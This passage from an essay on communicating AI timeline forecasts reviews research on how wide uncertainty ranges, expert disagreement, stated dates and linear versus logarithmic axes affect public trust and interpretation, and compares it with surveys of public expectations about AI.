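Giving a range can sometimes increase trust. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed a representative sample of 1,174 American adults a forecast that the sea would rise about 4 feet in the next 100 years. Some participants also read a worst case, and others read both a best case ("as little as 1 foot") and a worst case ("as much as 7 feet"). According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility*, the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read both cases than among those who read only the 4-foot forecast. Adding only the worst case did not have this effect.

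Half the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". The share of this group with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the estimate. A later literature review lists the combined message as having no significant effect, so it is safer to conclude that the addition cancelled the benefit of the range than that it did lasting harm.

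The addition also changed more than the amount of uncertainty. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe explains that participants also learned that global warming would intensify storms, which would drive sea water further inland. This new danger could have affected their view of the scientists, and so could the fact that the uncertainty about it allowed only for more damage, not less.

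The finding is awkward for an AI forecaster because even with an honest range of "3 to 100 years", the date may fall outside the interval or the event may never happen. Howe and colleagues gave participants what sounded like absolute limits, and van der Bles and colleagues described the ends of a 95% interval as a minimum and a maximum. In the flood experiment, stating the coverage made the geologist with the wider range look more competent, but it also tells readers that the outcome may fall outside the range. These trust experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

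### Disagreement, measurement and missing knowledge

A forecast can be uncertain because measurements and models are imprecise, because nobody has the relevant knowledge, or because experts disagree. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants into categories that partly match these causes. "Technical" uncertainty covers ranges, probabilities and margins of error. "Deficient" uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, and "consensus" uncertainty is disagreement among experts or pieces of evidence. A fourth category, "scientific" uncertainty, covers reminders that any finding may later change, but few experiments have tested it.

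Most of the negative effects came from experiments that showed disagreement. Many were effects on belief in a claim or on how certain the scientists seemed, so they do not all amount to a loss of trust. Gustafson and Rice slightly overstate the case when they report no negative effects of technical uncertainty, because their table includes the loss of perceived expertise in Johnson and Slovic's experiments.

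Messages about missing knowledge had mixed effects, possibly because the category combines very different messages. In one experiment, scientists and journalists seemed more trustworthy when they described the specific limitations of a cancer study. Gustafson and Rice put van der Bles and colleagues' phrase "somewhat higher or lower" in the same category, although it gives readers no idea what knowledge is missing or why.

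A more recent synthesis of 43 articles, Guo, Liu and Chen's *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (2025), found less difference between the effects of disagreement and ranges. Neither disagreement nor technical uncertainty had a detectable effect on credibility, and both made attitudes slightly more negative, by 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations. Acknowledging the limits of knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. But *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025) compared the two kinds of message directly and found a larger difference. In a scenario about whether a medicine worked, people rated sources that contradicted each other about half a standard deviation less credible than sources whose information was ambiguous.

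AI forecasts contain all three kinds of uncertainty, often mixed together. Most of the width of Ord's "3 to 100 years" reflects missing knowledge about how AI research will go, and some reflects his view that disagreement among well-informed people should make each of them less sure. Hardly any comes from imprecise measurement, although the numerical range makes the uncertainty look technical. Lifland also expressed missing knowledge as a number when he moved the late end of his interval later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. The averaged curve from the survey of AI researchers makes disagreement look like technical uncertainty.

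The same forecasts can also look like a dispute between experts, as when an article contrasts Kokotajlo's 2030 with the surveyed researchers' 2116 for full automation of every occupation. Much of that disagreement comes from different definitions. The experiments suggest that readers would find one combined range more credible than conflicting forecasts. A communicator who combines forecasts for that reason should still say that the experts disagree, or readers will assume that each expert is as uncertain as the combined range implies.

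### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

A forecaster can be confident that the arrival date is very uncertain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, that separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecasts, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

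Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes research in which participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, participants were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. One exception was that they disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

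In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would act on advice that came with a confidence interval. Participants could use an adviser's forecast or their own, and in all but one of the studies they used the adviser's more often when it included an interval. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, but there was no sign that intervals made people less willing to use the advice.

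On this evidence, Kokotajlo's short answer, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", is a risky way to be candid. It gives a single date with a vague admission of uncertainty, much like the sentence that reduced trust the most in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. A forecaster with the same beliefs could say "I put the chance at 50% by 2030 and 80% between 2027 and some time after 2050". This admits at least as much uncertainty but sounds more carefully considered.

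Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with certain advice, while Løhre and colleagues compared wide ranges with narrow ones in their climate experiments and found that people thought the team with the narrower range had more expertise. This does not necessarily conflict with Gaertig and Simmons's results, since people may welcome a range and still prefer a narrow one.

### From the tested ranges to a century

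The table lists the width ratios of the ranges in these experiments and in the climate and lava forecasts from the previous section. The studies of those two forecasts tested judgements of certainty and competence more than trust.

| Study | Quantity | Range | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues | Unemployed people | 1,413,000–1,555,000 | 1.1 |
| Van der Bles and colleagues, BBC News | Unemployment rate | 3.7–4.1% | 1.1 |
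| Van der Bles and colleagues | Tigers in India | 1,945–2,491 | 1.3 |
| Kerr and colleagues | Current daily deaths | 439–698 | 1.6 |
| Van der Bles and colleagues | Past warming | 0.65–1.06°C | 1.6 |
| Van der Bles and colleagues | Net migration from the EU | 68,000–132,000 | 1.9 |
| Løhre and colleagues, narrow range | Future warming | 2.2–5.4°C | 2.5 |
| Kerr and colleagues | Next week's daily deaths | 371–1,081 | 2.9 |
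| Kerr and colleagues | Infected people needing hospital care | 10–34% | 3.4 |
| Løhre and colleagues, wide range | Future warming | 1.1–6.4°C | 5.8 |
| Howe and colleagues | Sea-level rise | 1–7 feet | 7 |
| Teigen and colleagues | Reach of a lava flow | 5–55 km | 11 |
| Van der Bles and colleagues | Fall in unemployment | 17,000–215,000 | 12.6 |
| Illustrative AI forecast | Years until arrival | 3–100 years | 33 |

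Only one of the trust experiments in the table, van der Bles and colleagues' third, used a ratio above ten. In it, 1,200 people read one of eight versions of an article about a fall in British unemployment. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" to the estimate of 116,000 lowered trust in the figures by 0.10 points on the seven-point scale. With about 150 people reading each version, the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.36, so a loss of half a point remains possible. The ratings also averaged trust in this figure with trust in a second one, the total number of unemployed people, which made the experiment a weaker test of the very wide range.

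Giving only "between 17,000 and 215,000", without the estimate, lowered trust in the figures by about half a point. This version most resembles a bare "3 to 100 years", so the result is weak evidence for giving the median as well. It is weak because "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust about as much despite including the estimate, and the difference between the ranges with and without an estimate could be due to chance. None of the versions significantly changed trust in the civil servants responsible, compared with the article that mentioned no uncertainty.

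The ratio of 12.6 overstates how closely this range resembles an AI forecast. The ratio is large because a fall in unemployment can be close to zero, which makes the lower end small. The upper end, 215,000, is still less than twice the estimate. Nearly every range in the table with a central estimate also has an upper end less than twice that estimate, and the highest relative to its estimate, Kerr and colleagues' 34%, is exactly twice the estimate of 17%. The upper end of Ord's forecast is about eight times the median, which was about 12 years away when he gave it. The illustrative curve with the same end points has a later median of 17 years, and its upper end is almost six times that. These experiments therefore tested nothing comparable to the long tail of late dates in an AI forecast.

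Most of the tested ranges also support the same conclusion at both ends. A range of 1 to 7 feet still means the sea will rise, and a range of 17,000 to 215,000 still means unemployment fell. But a forecast of arrival in 3 to 100 years covers dates that call for very different plans. A reader who wants to know what to do may find that range useless and blame the forecaster. The experiments gave participants little reason to react this way.

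A forecaster who gives a median probably loses little personal credibility by adding a numerical range, and a vague admission of uncertainty is probably riskier. The width of the range may still matter, though. Van der Bles and colleagues varied the width in their second experiment and found little effect on trust, but the ratios went only from 1.05 to 1.2, and readers may not have known whether a spread of 284,000 unemployed people was large. A 2012 experiment by Longman and colleagues on the side effects of medicines, with 120 participants, provides some evidence of a threshold. Gustafson and Rice note that only its widest range had significant effects, and Kerr and colleagues cite it among studies suggesting that people trust very large ranges less. If trust does fall sharply beyond some width, a century-wide forecast is likely to exceed that width.

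Research from 2025 and 2026 has improved the evidence on the average effect of admitting uncertainty more than the evidence on extremely wide ranges. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies found no significant effect. Most of the studies used fictitious situations without a real communicator. According to *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a summary of the analysis in the media magazine Reporterzy.info, 16 expressed uncertainty only in words. The overall result therefore depends heavily on messages unlike "3 to 100 years".

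Individual experiments also show that a numerical margin can reduce trust. In trials reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025), people read about a study of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language description made the information seem less trustworthy in Norway, but the drop in the United States was much smaller and not statistically significant. In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) suggest from an experiment on articles about brain imaging that trust may depend on whether scientists express as much uncertainty as a knowledgeable audience will tolerate. An audience that already regards predicted dates for AI developments as guesswork may tolerate a range of a century, while officials used to economic forecasts may expect a much narrower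 one.

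## Which part of the range readers take away: reassurance and alarm

Readers who trust a forecaster and accept "3 to 100 years" as an honest answer may still focus on the three years and feel alarmed, focus on the hundred and feel reassured, or settle on a date in between. The range alone does not indicate which to choose, so their choice depends partly on how they think the probability is spread across the range and partly on what they already feared, wanted or expected.

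### Filling in the range

Readers of the same range differ in which values they think are most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how readers think values are distributed between a range's lower and upper numbers. Some readers imagine roughly a bell curve, with the middle values most likely, while others treat all the values as about equally likely. Readers responded in much the same way whether the range described a probability or an outcome, such as a temperature. They were more likely to imagine a bell curve if they were better with numbers or saw a best estimate beside the range. Simple graphs made readers' interpretations more alike.

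Researchers have not settled how numerical skill affects the way people interpret a range. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, the more numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall, but they were also more prone to assume a roughly flat distribution. Communicators therefore can't assume that engineers or economists will all interpret a range the same way.

For a forecast of an arrival date, both pictures are wrong in the same direction. The table compares the illustrative forecast from the first section with how two readers might interpret it if they had seen only "3 to 100 years". Both take the numbers as a minimum and a maximum. One reader spreads the probability evenly between them. The other puts the peak halfway, at 51.5 years, with the probability falling in a straight line on each side.

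| Years from now | Forecaster's chance of arrival by then | Reader who spreads it evenly | Reader who puts the peak halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34% | 7% | 1% |
| 25 | 61% | 23% | 10% |
| 50 | 78% | 48% | 47% |

Both readers have filled in the range in a way that is natural, at least for someone who thinks in ordinary years, and concluded that arrival within a decade is very unlikely. Neither wants to be reassured or distrusts the forecaster.

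Stating the coverage would correct some of this. A reader who spread 80% of the probability evenly between 3 and 100 years, and knew that another 10% came before year 3, would put the chance of arrival within five years at 12%, not far from the forecaster's 18%. But the same reader would put the chance of arrival within ten years at only 16%, less than half the forecaster's figure, because they can't infer the early peak from the coverage.

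Adding a best estimate might help more, but the evidence for this is indirect. Dieckmann and colleagues treated the bell curve as the correct interpretation of a range, and found that a best estimate moved readers towards it. The bell curve is a sensible standard for many scientific measurements, but an AI forecast is skewed. A reader told "about 17 years, with a range of 3 to 100" would have to picture half of the probability in the first 17 years and the other half spread over everything later, and these studies don't show how many readers would manage this.

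### Room for a preferred date

Readers may also think the values they want to be true are more likely. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies of motivated reasoning, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of a conclusion one already wants. Participants' motives and worldviews affected which values inside an ambiguous range they thought likely. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numerical skill and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). It was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

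The ambiguity in those studies was about how likely the different values in a range were, not how wide the range was. But a wide range does leave more for the reader to decide. Suppose two forecasters each give an 80% interval, with a 10% chance on either side. If the interval is 8 to 15 years, anyone who accepts it must put the chance of arrival within 20 years at 90% or more. If it is 3 to 100 years, a reader can put that chance anywhere from 10% to 90% without contradicting the forecaster. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate can choose a figure near 10%, someone campaigning for regulation can choose one near 90%, and both can truthfully say they accept the forecast.

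*The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* (Doyle, Johnston and colleagues, 2011) reviews earlier research suggesting that stated uncertainty lets people justify inaction or pursue their own agenda, and that it makes a risk seem higher or lower depending on their attitudes. Officials may likewise pick whichever date suits a policy they already favour.

Motivated reasoning should make readers disagree more than it shifts their estimates overall. The average date estimate could therefore hide its effect, just as average ratings can hide opposite changes in trust.

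### The pull of the worse estimate

One common explanation of why uncertainty might alarm people is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment in 1961 that seems to show it. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people choose to draw from the first urn when offered a prize for a red ball, and choose it again when the same prize is for a black ball. No single belief about the second urn can justify both choices, because if it holds fewer than 50 red balls, it must hold more than 50 black ones.

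Whether readers know the odds in an AI forecast depends on how much of it the forecaster states. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and a reader who hears that figure is like someone drawing from the first urn. A reader who hears only "3 to 100 years" is closer to someone drawing from the second, because the range leaves that chance almost entirely open. If that reader dreads AI, ambiguity aversion would lead them to act as if the chance were high. A patient waiting for AI to find a cure might instead act as if it were low. So ambiguity aversion predicts pessimism, which amounts to alarm only if the reader thinks an early arrival would be bad.

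In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) measured how strong the effect is for environmental risks. They recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine having to move to one of two areas. Two studies of Area A disagreed about the risk of a nerve disease caused by pollution. Area B had a single known risk, which a computer program adjusted until the participant found the two areas equally attractive. A participant who gave both studies equal weight would find them equally attractive when Area B's risk was at the midpoint of the two estimates, which was always 175 cases per million.

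When the studies estimated 150 and 200 cases, the average answer was 178. When they estimated 110 and 240, the average rose to 191, and 13 of the 58 participants answered 240, giving no weight to the more favourable study. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that more ambiguity made people judge the risk to be higher, and that reacting only to the worst number could explain some public alarms about tampered medicines and contaminated food.

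However, the order of the two estimates mattered at least as much as which was worse, and most of the apparent alarm in the first version of the experiment was a preference for the number given last. When other participants read the same pair with 240 first and 110 second, their average answer was 170, slightly below the midpoint, and only 1 of 29 chose 240. A simple average of the two orders is about 181, which is 3% above the midpoint, and with so few participants even that gap could be due to chance. Telling people that one study was more recent made them favor the second number more strongly. A quarter of participants answered 240 when the later study gave that number. When it gave 110, a quarter answered 110 and the average fell to 159.

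Forecasters nearly always give the smaller number first. If the order effect carries over to dates, readers told "3 to 100 years" should lean towards 100. This is a loose extrapolation. Participants compared two separate studies whose estimates differed by a factor of 2.2 at most, while "3 to 100 years" is a single statement whose ends differ by a factor of 33. An article that contrasts one expert's early date with another's late one is a closer match, and its writer chooses which date comes last.

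A skewed range can also draw attention to one end. In another part of the experiment, participants read that studies of a fatal lymph cancer gave an average of 130 cases per million. One group was told that the estimates ran from 125 to 155, so the truth might be much worse than the average but hardly any better. A second group was told that they ran from 105 to 135. The first group's average answer was significantly higher, while the second group's stayed almost exactly at 130. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that people were reacting more to fear of the worst case than to the spread.

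By that reasoning, the shape of an AI forecast is not especially alarming, because its long tail is on the late side. In the illustrative forecast, the early end of the range is 14 years before the median and the late end is 83 years after it. A reader who fears an early arrival is in much the same position as the second group, for whom the bad surprise was small and the good one large. But the comparison holds only for readers who judge the gap between two dates by the number of years. Someone who thinks preparing in 3 years is many times harder than preparing in 17 may still find the early end frightening.

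In Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, the subject was climate change and the results were calmer. The 608 participants, mostly economics students, marked on drawings of thermometers how warm they expected their region to be in the decade from 2011 to 2020. They then saw one forecast attributed to government scientists and another attributed to environmental groups, and could revise their own. Cameron modelled the revised forecast as a weighted average:

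revised forecast = w₀ × own earlier forecast + w₁ × scientists' forecast + w₂ × environmental groups' forecast

Cameron uses "alarmist learner" in Viscusi and Magat's sense, for someone whose weights on outside information, w₁ and w₂, add up to more than one. Such a person overshoots even the outside forecasts. Cameron found no sign of this on average. All three weights added up to about one, so participants ended up somewhere among the forecasts in front of them. This counts against the idea that conflicting information makes people panic, but it does not rule out the effect that Viscusi and colleagues reported, because people could keep the total at one and still favour the worse of the two outside forecasts.

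Cameron also found that the further apart the two outside forecasts were, the more weight participants gave to their own earlier view. One would expect this from people who think they can learn little from experts who disagree. Cameron suggests the effect is strong enough that groups with an interest in the outcome could exploit it by spreading confusion among the people most susceptible to it. For AI forecasts, the finding implies that a reader who hears "four years" from one expert and "ninety years" from another will mostly keep their earlier view. It is unknown whether a single forecaster's wide range has the same effect, but this seems likely when the reader knows that the range reflects disagreement.

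### Placing the event late in the window

Geologists regularly forecast the chance of an eruption within a set period, such as the next ten years. A forecast that AI has an 80% chance of arriving between 3 and 100 years from now is similar. Researchers in New Zealand have studied how people spread the chance in such a forecast across its time period.

In the 2011 study, Doyle and colleagues surveyed 179 people, about half of them scientists and the rest mainly from civil defence, emergency services and utilities. In one question, participants read that volcanologists saw a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption in the next 10 years, and that it was now the first day of year 1. They rated the likelihood of an eruption in year 1 and in several later years, on a seven-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain". Nothing in the statement made any year riskier than another. Of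 the 74 people who rated both year 1 and year 10, 45 gave them the same rating, 23 rated year 10 as more likely, and 6 rated it as less likely. The average rating rose from 4.60 for year 1 to 5.12 for year 10. In another group, who read "within the next 10 years" instead of "in the next 10 years", the average rose from 4.71 to 4.89, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers worried that people who expect an eruption towards the end of the window will put off preparing for it. But many readers, though they thought the first year safer than the last, still greatly overestimated its risk. If the yearly chance is constant, a 68–88% chance over ten years is only about 11–19% for a single year, which is "unlikely" on the survey's own scale. Yet 58% of those who read "in" and 65% of those who read "within" rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher. Many of them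 had apparently applied the ten-year chance to each year.

Some participants may have misread "in year 10" as "by year 10", which would have justified a higher rating. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a cumulative chance can never fall and the average ratings were lower for year 15 than for year 10. Participants also rated an eruption in year 15 about as likely as one in year 1, even though the forecast covered only ten years. Similarly, a reader told that AI will probably arrive "between 3 and 100 years from now" may not treat either number as a sharp boundary.

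Later studies also found that people judged an event more likely towards the end of the forecast period, over very different lengths of time. Doyle, McClure and colleagues, in *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, found this for periods of less than a week. Changing "in" to "within" no longer helped, and scientists did no better than anyone else. In *A tale of two cities*, McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015) gave 102 people in Wellington a forecast for an earthquake over 50 years, and they too judged the risk to be higher towards the end. In Christchurch, after a recent series of destructive earthquakes, 98 people judged the risk of a large aftershock. Their estimates rose at first and then levelled off. Aftershocks actually become rarer over time, but even these people, who had lived through them, did not judge the risk to be greatest at the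 start.

A statement that draws attention to the near future can reduce people's tendency to expect an event late in the forecast period, but apparently only over short periods. After earthquakes struck near Wellington in 2013, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, added such an "anchoring" statement to forecasts. It reduced the tendency in an aftershock forecast covering periods from 24 hours to a week, but the tendency persisted in a forecast covering up to a year. People who had felt the shaking, or had been nervous or afraid, thought future earthquakes more likely.

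Readers who expect the event later than the forecast implies would misread an AI forecast more badly than an eruption forecast, because the AI forecast puts so much of its probability in the early years. In the illustrative forecast, the chance of arrival is 34% in the first ten years and a little over 1% between years 90 and 100. Anyone who thinks the last decade is at least as likely as the first has the forecast almost backwards. But none of the experiments tested a window as long as a century, and the earthquake results may not carry over to AI. Many people believe that pressure builds up in the ground until it causes an earthquake, which would make a later earthquake seem more likely. People who think AI is improving steadily may reason similarly, but those who think it is a passing bubble would not.

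In the Wellington and Christchurch study, participants also rated how likely they were to prepare. McClure and colleagues found that these ratings stayed constant across the window while perceived risk rose. A reader who wrongly expects an event late in a range may therefore be just as willing to prepare for it now.

### Which end is news

Whether a very wide forecast alarms or reassures the public depends on what people already think. If an expert forecasts that AI will match people in "3 to 100 years", a reader who thought it never would learns that the expert thinks it probably will, possibly very soon. A reader who expected it within five years learns that it may take much longer.

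The most detailed evidence comes from *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), which reports a survey of 1,026 adults in Sweden between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if they said yes, chose the period in which they expected it. The table groups the answers for four of the developments.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
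|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as people | 13% | 15% | 72% |

For most of these Swedes, then, even the far end of a 3-to-100-year forecast for human-level AI would be earlier than they expected. Fors Connolly and colleagues describe their respondents as placing such AI more than 20 years away, but among those who expected it at all, only about a fifth placed it that far off, and nearly half chose 10 years or less. The forecast would bring the date forward for the many who answered "never" and might well push it back for those who expected human-level AI fairly soon.

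Several features of the survey could have inflated the "never" answers. Respondents had to choose between "will" and "will not" before they saw any dates, so a person who thought the chance was 40% had to say it would not happen. The question also asked about all types of jobs, and the researchers point out that AI experts themselves gave much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Only a quarter of those invited took part. The survey also dates from 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then.

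American polls suggest earlier dates. In a survey by the research firm Public First, 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost unchanged from 56% a year earlier. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports an older survey in which Americans on average put a 50% chance on such AI by 2026, sooner than experts did at the time. The Swedish and American answers probably differ more because of the questions than because of the countries, since a machine can seem as intelligent as a person without being able to do a plumber's job.

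By 2026, the American public no longer expected AI to advance sooner than experts did, at least on specific milestones. In the spring survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The institute also asked the same people to rate how important AI would be by 2040, as it had nine months earlier, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by only 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25.

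That stability is surprising, because Americans had noticed that AI was advancing quickly. In March 2026, a slight majority of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and seven in ten thought it would cut jobs. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, although it had been 40% in 2023. People can evidently become more worried about AI without changing their minds much about how far it will advance by a given date.

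These results make it hard to say in general which end of a wide range will stand out. Someone who expects powerful AI in the late 2030s, as many Americans do, would find nothing new in Ord's median of 2038, but the width of the forecast would be new to them. The early end would probably matter more to someone who feels unprepared, and the late end to someone who already suspects hype. For the Swedes who answered "never", the main news is that an expert expects powerful AI at all.

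### Three dates, little difference

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether an early or a late date for AI changes what people think. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would bring job losses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no timeline. According to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), published by UC Merced, Menon's university, the text cited expert predictions that machines could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

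Menon and Zhang were testing an idea from construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. If so, a threat two years away should feel more real than one 36 years away, and people should want the government to do more about it. In general, however, earlier dates did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, concern about technological unemployment was higher than in the control group, but policy preferences were no different. They point to a larger body of research in which making a risk feel closer did not necessarily raise support for policies against it.

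The oddest result was that, when each group was compared separately with the control group, only the people who had read the latest date, 2060, were significantly more worried about losing their jobs. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That is plausible, since a person who reads in March 2024 that machines will take over teaching and nursing by 2026 may not believe it, and so may not be alarmed.

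But chance could also explain this pattern. Each group had about 600 people, if the groups were equal in size, and reading any of the dates had only a small effect. With three small effects of similar size, chance could easily make one statistically significant and not the other two. Showing that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did requires comparing those two groups directly, and the published summaries report no such comparison. The safer conclusion is that the earliest date was not noticeably more alarming than the latest.

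The experiment used single dates, not ranges, so it cannot show how people react to "between 2026 and 2060". But its three dates were roughly 2, 6 and 36 years ahead, counted from March 2024, so the first and last were as far apart as the ends of a very wide forecast. Someone who takes away only one end of such a range is in much the same position as a participant who read only "2026" or only "2060". If those two groups of participants want the same policies, which end of a range people remember may matter less than communicators fear.

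This evidence is limited in several ways. Participants read about job loss, and people might react more strongly to an early date for AI that could take over the world. They also read only one short text, whereas the public hears some dates repeatedly. According to UC Merced, Menon and Zhang did not test whether people found the expert forecasts credible and could not track how individuals' views changed over time. The survey took place in early 2024, when far fewer people had seen AI do a skilled worker's job, and a similar group today might find a date two years ahead more believable.

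The first section proposed, as one sign of evasion, that people who read "3 to 100 years" would give the same date estimates as people who read nothing. The results also make that sign harder to interpret, because according to the university's account, even a definite year hardly changed participants' estimates of when job losses would come. An experiment on wide ranges would therefore need a comparison group that read a single date. Without one, researchers who found no effect could blame the width of the range when people were reluctant to revise their expectations about AI at all.

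A small average effect can hide strong reactions in some people. In the nerve disease experiment, the median answer rose only from 175 to 180 when the two studies disagreed more widely, but more than a fifth of participants adopted the worst figure. The small rise in concern that Menon and Zhang found could come from a slight shift in almost everyone or from alarm in a few people. The difference matters in politics because, as Viscusi and colleagues warned, people who react to the extremes may greatly influence how society responds to a risk.

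## How log scales and units of time change the message

Changing a graph's axis or the unit of time can change the date readers take away from a forecast, even if every probability stays the same. The choice hardly matters for a narrow range. The middle of "8 to 15 years" is 11.5 years on a linear axis and about 11 on a log axis. For a wide range such as "3 to 100 years", the midpoints are 51.5 and about 17 years.

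### One interval on two bars

Suppose a newspaper draws the range as a horizontal bar from 3 years to 100. The ten years from 3 to 13 fill about 10% of the bar on a linear axis, but far more on a log axis, where ratios set the lengths:

share of the log bar = ln(13/3) / ln(100/3) ≈ 1.47 / 3.51 ≈ 42%

In the illustrative forecast, those ten years hold about 32% of the probability, which is 40% of the 80% covered by the whole interval. They take up about that share of the log bar, but only about a quarter as much of the linear bar.

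| Years from now | Share of linear bar | Share of log bar | Probability | Share of the interval's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–13 | 10% | 42% | 32% | 40% |
| 13–50 | 38% | 38% | 36% | 45% |
| 50–100 | 52% | 20% | 12% | 15% |

The previous section described readers who treat the ends of the range as the minimum and maximum possible values and spread the probability evenly between them. If they judge likelihood by length along the bar, their estimates will depend on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic.

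| Years from now | Forecaster's chance of arrival by then | Reader who spreads it evenly along the linear bar | Reader who spreads it evenly along the log bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 2% | 15% |
| 10 | 34% | 7% | 34% |
| 25 | 61% | 23% | 60% |
| 50 | 78% | 48% | 80% |

The second reader misunderstands the forecast in the same two ways as the first but still ends up close to it. This is partly because the example uses a lognormal curve, which is always symmetrical on a log axis. But the log bar would also suit Ord's own forecast better. His median was about 12 years away, which is 9% of the way along the linear bar and 40% of the way along the log bar.

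One drawback of a log axis is that it never reaches zero, so the designer has to decide where it starts. The stretch from 1 to 3 years takes up about as much room as the stretch from 33 to 100. One year is a reasonable place to start, since the illustrative forecast gives only about a 2% chance of arrival before then. Starting at one month instead would lengthen an axis that ends at 100 years by about half. Neither a log axis nor a linear one has a place for "never".

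### Why the peak moves

If the newspaper draws the whole probability curve instead of a bar, switching from a linear to a log axis moves the peak from 2.7 years to 17 years, as the first section noted. This happens because the curve's height shows probability per unit of the horizontal axis, and that unit is a year on a linear axis but a multiple, such as a doubling, on a log axis.

Counted per year, the early date wins. A one-year window around 2.7 years has about a 4% chance of containing the event, while a one-year window around 17 years has less than 2%. Counted per doubling, the order reverses. The doubling centred on 2.7 years runs only from 1.9 to 3.8 years and has an 8% chance, while the one centred on 17 years runs from about 12 to 24 and has a 20% chance. In general, for a time t,

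height on the log axis = t × height on the linear axis

if one measures the log axis in natural logarithms. Multiplying by t raises the later part of the curve, which moves the peak from exp(μ − σ²) to exp(μ), the median. Graphing software that merely stretches the horizontal axis skips this step. It leaves the peak at 2.7 years, and the area under the curve no longer represents probability. A graph of the chance of arrival *by* each date avoids the problem, since that chance is the same number on either axis.

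On a linear axis, a bar may reassure readers because most of its length lies in the distant future, while a curve may alarm them because its only prominent feature is a peak less than three years away. A log axis puts the middle of the bar and the top of the curve at the same date, 17 years away, but readers may mistake that for the most likely time of arrival. Any particular year around then is less likely than one around year 3.

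### How well people read log graphs

Most of the evidence on whether people can read log axes comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers often used them to plot cases and deaths. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020), 2,074 US residents looked at a graph of American deaths up to 18 April 2020, with either a linear or a log vertical axis, and said in which of two successive weeks deaths had increased more. According to the researchers' summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% answered correctly with the linear graph and 41% with the log graph, though the two groups were about equally confident.

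A similar question about an invented infection produced a wider gap. The published regression implies that about 92% answered correctly with the linear graph and 10% with the log graph. People who were guessing would have done much better than 10%, so most of the log group probably read the graph as if its axis were linear and took a flatter line to mean fewer new deaths.

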